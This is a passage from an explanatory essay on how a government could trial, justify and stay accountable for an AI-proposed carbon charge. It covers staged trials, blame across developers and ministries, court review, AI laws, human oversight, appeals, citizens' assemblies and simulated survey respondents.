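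Suppose that two-year changes in emissions vary between districts with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the charge. The standard error of the measured effect is then 6 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 1.55 points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With only five districts in each group, the margin would be almost 9 points, too wide to distinguish an 8 per cent fall from no fall.

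Parliament writes the conditions for continuing into the law before anyone knows the results:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal, six months | Two districts receive mock bills and dividend statements, and no money changes hands | Auditors find no errors in 300 randomly chosen accounts |
| Trial, two years | 30 of the 60 districts pay $100 a tonne for heating and driving | Emissions fall by at least 5 per cent compared with the other 30, and at most one in 20 of the poorest fifth of residents loses over $200 a year |
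| Low national charge, three years | Everyone pays $50 a tonne on all emissions | National emissions stay below a published limit, and the same protection for the poorest fifth holds |
| Full national charge, five years | Everyone pays $100 a tonne | Parliament votes to renew it |

The figure of 300 accounts comes from the 3/*n* rule, because finding no errors in that many supports an error rate under 1 per cent. The 5 per cent threshold balances the risk of failing a charge whose true effect is 8 per cent against the risk of passing one whose true effect is only 2 per cent. Each would happen by chance about one time in 40. If the true effect is exactly 5 per cent, the charge is equally likely to pass or fail, as with any threshold when the true effect equals it.

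If the charge misses a repeal threshold, it lapses without a further vote. Ministers who have staked their reputations on the policy then can't save it by explaining the result away, although parliament could still amend the law. The last stage has a sunset clause, which ends the charge on a set date unless parliament renews it. This lets members drop the policy because of a harm that nobody thought to measure.

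If the measured fall is 6 per cent, the charge passes the test. The AI's prediction of a fall of at least 5 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.01, and its estimate of 8 per cent is within the margin of error. This is only one trial, but it tests the kind of causal forecast that tournaments leave out.

People also respond differently when the charge might lapse. A family is less likely to buy a new boiler that will last 15 years if the charge may end in two, so the trial may understate the effect of a permanent charge. It may instead overstate the effect if people postpone long drives until the trial ends.

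The lottery is also hard on frequent drivers in the chosen districts, who lose money while similar people a mile away don't. Letting districts volunteer would be kinder, but willing districts probably have fewer such drivers. A fairer option is for all 60 districts to join eventually, in an order set by lottery, though the comparison would then last only until the later districts joined.

### What the trial would leave untested

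Letting a law lapse doesn't undo everything that happened under it. If the national charge closes a steelworks, the works probably won't reopen when the charge ends. Starting at $50 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The district trial can't rule out rare disasters either. Even if none of the 30 districts loses a major employer, the true rate of such losses could still be almost 10 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. The trial is also a poor test for heavy industry, which a charge on heating and driving barely affects.

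Some effects appear only when the whole economy pays the charge. Carmakers won't design new models for 30 districts, and refineries won't change their prices for them. A national charge could affect wages, exports and where companies build factories. The $50 stage would expose the country to these effects, but it would leave no untaxed districts for comparison.

The trial also provides little evidence about 2060, because its result fits very different forecasts equally well. A fall of 6 per cent after two years could grow to 40 per cent as families replace their cars and boilers, or shrink to nothing as they get used to the price.

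## Who answers for the policy, and how can citizens contest it?

If a carbon charge fails its trial, or a steelworks closes because of it, residents will want someone to explain what went wrong and put it right. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an account giver, who must explain and justify their conduct, and an account holder, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A minister who defends the charge before a parliament that can remove her is accountable to parliament, but posting the same defence on a website doesn't make her accountable to its readers, because they can't make her answer questions.

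An AI system can answer questions about its proposal, but its answers may not reflect how it reached that proposal, and nobody can vote it out, so people have to answer for it. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines accountability as answerability, and one of its conditions is that the party giving an account recognises the authority of the party it answers to. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* argues that public debate focuses too much on the opacity of algorithms, and that accountability also needs forums, shared norms and sanctions. A ministry could publish its entire carbon model and remain unaccountable if nobody had both the job of examining it and the power to act.

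### Where the blame can get lost

Suppose the charge hurts people in villages without buses because the AI assumed that everyone could take one. Five parties could have prevented this, and each has an excuse:

| Party | Part in the policy | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a general-purpose language model | We didn't design it to set taxes |
| Supplier | Turned the model into a tax-planning product | The developer changed the model after we sold the product |
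| Agency | Wrote the instructions and checked the draft | The supplier wouldn't tell us how the product works |
| Minister | Approved the price | I relied on the agency |
| Parliament | Passed the law | Nobody told us about the assumption |

Critics warn of an "accountability gap" in AI. However, Lechterman (2021) observes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that people use the word "accountability" in widely different ways.

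SweetREX, a tool the US DOGE Service offered to agencies for finding regulations to repeal, runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that the government therefore probably does not fully know how Google trained the model, though the law requires agencies to account for how they reach their decisions.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. In the carbon example, this could be a junior official who had ten minutes to check the data on buses.

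A government can reduce both risks by settling in advance who answers to whom. The minister could answer to parliament for the whole policy, including the model's mistakes, while the agency and supplier answer to her. The supplier's contract would have to let auditors question its engineers and require it to keep the exact version of the model that produced the proposal. Constantino's *Accountable AI* likewise argues that both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them need obligations.

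In May 2026, an American court refused to let officials blame a chatbot for their decision to cancel grants. Two DOGE staff members had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. According to Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, the government said that the exchange had merely provided context. The court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected the defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

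The court found that decisions about particular grants violated free speech and equal protection, so the case doesn't settle who would answer for a mistake in a general policy that no prompt had asked for. Saved prompts proved valuable, though, because they gave the judge unusually clear evidence of the officials' motives.

### Would people challenge an AI's decision?

People might give up on a complaint if nobody seemed to be responsible for the decision. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, tested this in a RAND experiment with 5,000 Americans. Participants read about someone who didn't get a job and someone wrongly refused unemployment benefits. In each case, the researchers randomly described the decision-maker as a human or an algorithm. The table shows how participants who thought the decision unfair said they were likely to respond. An asterisk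 marks a statistically significant difference between the algorithm and the human.

| Who decided what | Would complain or appeal | Would sue | Would join a class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, job | 48.5% | 24.6% | 48.0%* |
| Human, job | 46.0% | 27.5% | 41.7%* |
| Algorithm, benefits | 87.2%* | 43.4% | 61.1%* |
| Human, benefits | 79.8%* | 41.0% | 55.8%* |

These percentages understate the difference, because many more people thought the algorithm's decision was unfair. In the job scenario, 65 per cent thought the decision was unfair when an algorithm made it, compared with 23 per cent when a human did. About 31 per cent of everyone who read about the algorithm thought its decision was unfair and would probably join a class action, compared with about 10 per cent of everyone who read about the human.

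It is easier to say one would sue than to sue, and the people in both scenarios had lost something specific. The driver who loses $700 a year to the carbon charge could spend more than that on a lawyer's first letter. Courts are also generally reluctant to hear a complaint that a tax is simply unwise.

In the same experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants had high confidence in the government to ensure that algorithms make fair decisions, compared with around half for technology companies and for non-governmental scientific organisations. A ministry that investigated its own AI-proposed policy would therefore start with little trust. It might do better to let residents question it directly. In a Dutch experiment with 1,574 people, which wasn't about AI, accountability to citizens raised the perceived legitimacy of public organisations (*Do political and social accountability arrangements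 increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?*).

### Reasons that a court can examine

Courts can demand reasons for some policies. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to justify most binding rules and take public comments. As Ascher explains, it also requires courts to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, this includes rules for which the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem" or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

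A judge can apply this test without understanding the AI. Suppose a few commenters warn an environmental agency that some villages have no bus service, and the agency then issues a carbon rule that never mentions those villages. A court could strike down the rule whether a person or a model missed the warning.

Using AI to sort comments makes such omissions more likely. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. Such a tally could be accurate and still leave out the only argument that matters. *AI-Generated Regulation* (2025) describes how the American Enterprise Institute compared an AI-drafted rule with the Department of Transportation's real one. The AI seemed to give too much weight to the number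 of comments on each side and too little to their evidence. That model is long out of date, but the same mistake would be just as serious in a newer one.

Lawyers are still working out what an agency must explain when an AI has done much of the drafting. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, start from an agency's existing duty to show its work in a record that a court can examine. Another piece in Notice & Comment says the agency should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. It argues that simply approving the output of an error-prone tool would be arbitrary. But The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) notes that legal scholars have assumed that the decision-makers under review are human.

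The stated reasons also have to be genuine. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. A justification that a language model wrote after officials had already decided could fail for the same reason, but challengers would need evidence, such as the prompts, to prove the decision came first.

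This kind of review has several gaps:

- It doesn't apply to laws passed by Congress. If Congress itself enacted the $100 charge, it wouldn't have to give any reasons, and a court could only ask whether the law was constitutional.
- An agency that loses can often issue the same rule again with a better explanation, which a language model makes very cheap to write.
- A victory may protect fewer people in future. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone.
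- Agencies sometimes act without proposing a rule at all. In May 2026, the health department announced by press release that it would use AI to reassess at least five years of audit records from recipients of federal money. The National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm* argues that hospitals have strong grounds to sue, but no court had tested that view when the article appeared.

### Laws written for AI

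Newer laws and directives on government AI mostly concern decisions about individuals:

| Instrument | What it mainly covers | Would it cover an AI-proposed carbon price? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits | Probably not, because proposing general policy isn't on the high-risk list |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or help make administrative decisions | Not the choice of the price, but possibly decisions on a household's dividend |
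| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly | Possibly, but the government would only have to publish a record |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. From August 2026, the Act also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could therefore publish an AI's justification for the charge without a label after an official had reviewed it.

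Canada's directive requires published impact assessments, explanations and a way to challenge decisions. It has been binding since April 2020, and older systems had until June 2026 to comply with its latest revision. The British standard comes closest to covering AI-proposed policy, but it gives residents no right to challenge what they read in a record. It has been compulsory for central government departments since 2024, under government policy rather than statute.

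American rules on AI use inside agencies have a similar gap. According to The National Law Review, the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't class several uses of AI as "high impact", including a planned tool for finding the "substantive material" in public comments and one already in use that ranks scientific studies for a review of air-quality standards. The agency justified at least one of these classifications by saying that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for decisions. But the people who write the standard may never see a study that the tool ranks low.

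### What a human signature adds

Many of these rules rely on a human to catch the AI's mistakes. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people usually cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the result worse. Green also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and blame the overseers later. He would require an agency to show beforehand that its reviewers can correct the algorithm, and then have the public or its representatives review that evidence.

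Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 on three experiments in which Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants in one of them, followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials defer more to algorithms than to people, but it doesn't show that they check either kind of advice well.

The instructions for a review can also determine its result. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes how SweetREX, an AI tool, was meant to work at the US housing department. The tool would recommend keeping or deleting each regulation, lawyers would review its recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions treated the proposed deletions as the default, and only employees who disagreed had to write down why. It is unclear whether the department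 repealed anything based on the tool's recommendations.

DOGE also claimed that the tool would cut the time needed to analyse more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. Even 36 hours allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee called the assumptions behind these figures "wildly incorrect".

For the carbon charge, a ministry could require officials to give written reasons for accepting each major assumption, instead of accepting it by default. Officials would need weeks rather than an afternoon to do this, and enough expertise to recalculate the price. They would also need the power to send the proposal back without proposing an alternative, and protection from superiors who wanted quick approval.

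The ministry could then measure how well reviewers check drafts by planting errors in practice ones. If reviewers found 12 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 18 to 45 per cent. Parliament would learn more from that figure than from a signature. However, reviewers might be better at finding wrong numbers than at noticing that a draft leaves out a village.

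Officials may value human control more than the public does. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) asked 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens about algorithms in child protection. Transparency and human discretion raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, but more among the administrators.

### The right to appeal

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) directly compares human involvement with other safeguards. In December 2019, the researchers showed 2,143 people in Britain pairs of AI systems for processing visas or parking permits and asked which they preferred. They varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system. The table gives these changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that could be due to chance.

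| Feature | Visas | Parking, little official discretion | Parking, wide official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 99% accurate, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none | +4 | +3* | +1* |

For visas, losing the right of appeal mattered about as much as a drop in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, which lowered acceptance by 8 points. Human involvement made little difference and didn't generally make people more tolerant of inaccuracy or secrecy. The table format may have made accuracy look more important than it would in real life, where citizens rarely know how accurate a system is. For a carbon price, there may be no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

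The right to appeal is also harder to apply to a general policy. The driver could show that the tax office had misread her odometer and get her bill corrected. But if her bill correctly applies a flawed policy, an official who can only check bills has to reject her appeal.

A government could solve this by treating appeals as evidence about the policy. Suppose 2,000 people appeal in the first year, and 900 of them live in villages without buses, where only 2 per cent of the population lives. An appeals body that published these figures and could require the minister to respond would expose the mistake, even if every bill were correct. People affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme often assumed that they had made the error, and published figures could have shown them that they weren't alone.

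### Assemblies and referendums

Appeals come after the harm, but a citizens' assembly could examine an AI's proposal before parliament votes. A lottery picks perhaps 100 residents, who spend several weekends questioning witnesses and then make recommendations. They could ask independent economists to criticise the carbon charge and have the AI recalculate the price with a lower discount rate or more help for rural drivers. They could then see which changes made a difference without understanding how the model works.

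An assembly of 100 people can't represent the whole country. If 2 per cent of residents live in villages without buses, a purely random assembly of that size has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such groups. A vote of 55 to 45 would also be weak evidence of what the country would decide, because the margin of error is about 10 points.

Governments can ignore an assembly too. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up climate measures that President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He later rejected some and weakened others. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals. The assembly, which met after the yellow-vest protests, had itself avoided proposing a higher carbon tax. An assembly examining an AI's carbon price should therefore be free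 to reject the idea entirely, and the government should have to answer each recommendation in writing.

A referendum gives everyone a vote, but usually only for or against. In 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon-pricing proposals in 2016 and 2018, but in 2024 about 62 per cent voted to keep a carbon market that had been running for nearly two years. The proposals differed, so experience of the policy may not explain the change, but the 2024 result is a reason to hold a referendum after a staged trial as well as before it. A binding vote would also give opponents the power to stop the policy.

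### Helping people accept a loss

Any vote leaves some residents on the losing side. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine, an AI system designed to find statements that more people could accept. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions moved closer together.

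The study involved more than 5,000 people, but they didn't talk to one another, and the researchers chose the questions. The system also didn't check participants' claims, so a group could agree on a well-written statement about the carbon charge that rested on a false belief about who would pay it.

Michiel Bakker, who helped create the Habermas Machine, later worked on an experiment about people who don't get their way. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. About half saw a chart of other participants and could hear recordings of the experiences behind their opinions. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

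The chart raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, which could be chance (p = 0.06), and support for the policies didn't measurably change. People can evidently respect a decision more without liking it more. Among those who had taken the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing.

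The researchers set the results themselves, rather than by a real vote, so that everyone would lose. They chose which profiles each participant saw to make the majority appear to be on the other side. The increase in trust was therefore in a staged decision. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but a government could use the same method to make a real policy look fairer than it was. Auditors would have to check that a public chart of residents' views represented everyone who had spoken.

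Participants also asked for things a chart can't provide. One wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass", and others wanted a way to revise the proposals. The driver would probably want both. Hearing a farmer explain why he fears drought might help her understand the carbon charge, but she would still need a way to get to work.

### Why simulated citizens are no substitute

Asking an AI what residents think would be quicker than asking them, but the answers can be inaccurate. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* tested this in 2026 with "digital twins" of the Americans on its survey panel. The twins, run on Claude Opus 4.6, answered nearly 300 questions that real people had answered at about the same time. Their results were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions. If such a poll showed 56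 per cent support for a carbon charge, an average error could put the true figure at 44 per cent.

The errors were hard to predict. The AI somewhat overestimated how many people worried about the cost of healthcare, but greatly underestimated how many worried about the price of electricity. On nearly half the questions, there was at least one answer that no AI respondent chose. The AI also exaggerated differences between groups. For example, it estimated that 97 per cent of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43 per cent. A simulated consultation could similarly show all rural residents opposing the charge and miss those who would gain from it.

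Switching models changed the errors without removing them. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude made them look more moderate. A ministry could therefore choose the model whose portrayal of public opinion best suited its policy.

Newer models may predict public opinion better, but even a perfect prediction wouldn't let residents hold anyone to account. A simulated resident can't appeal a decision, vote against the minister or mention a bus route that closed last week. Officials could still use simulated residents to find confusing questions before surveying real people.
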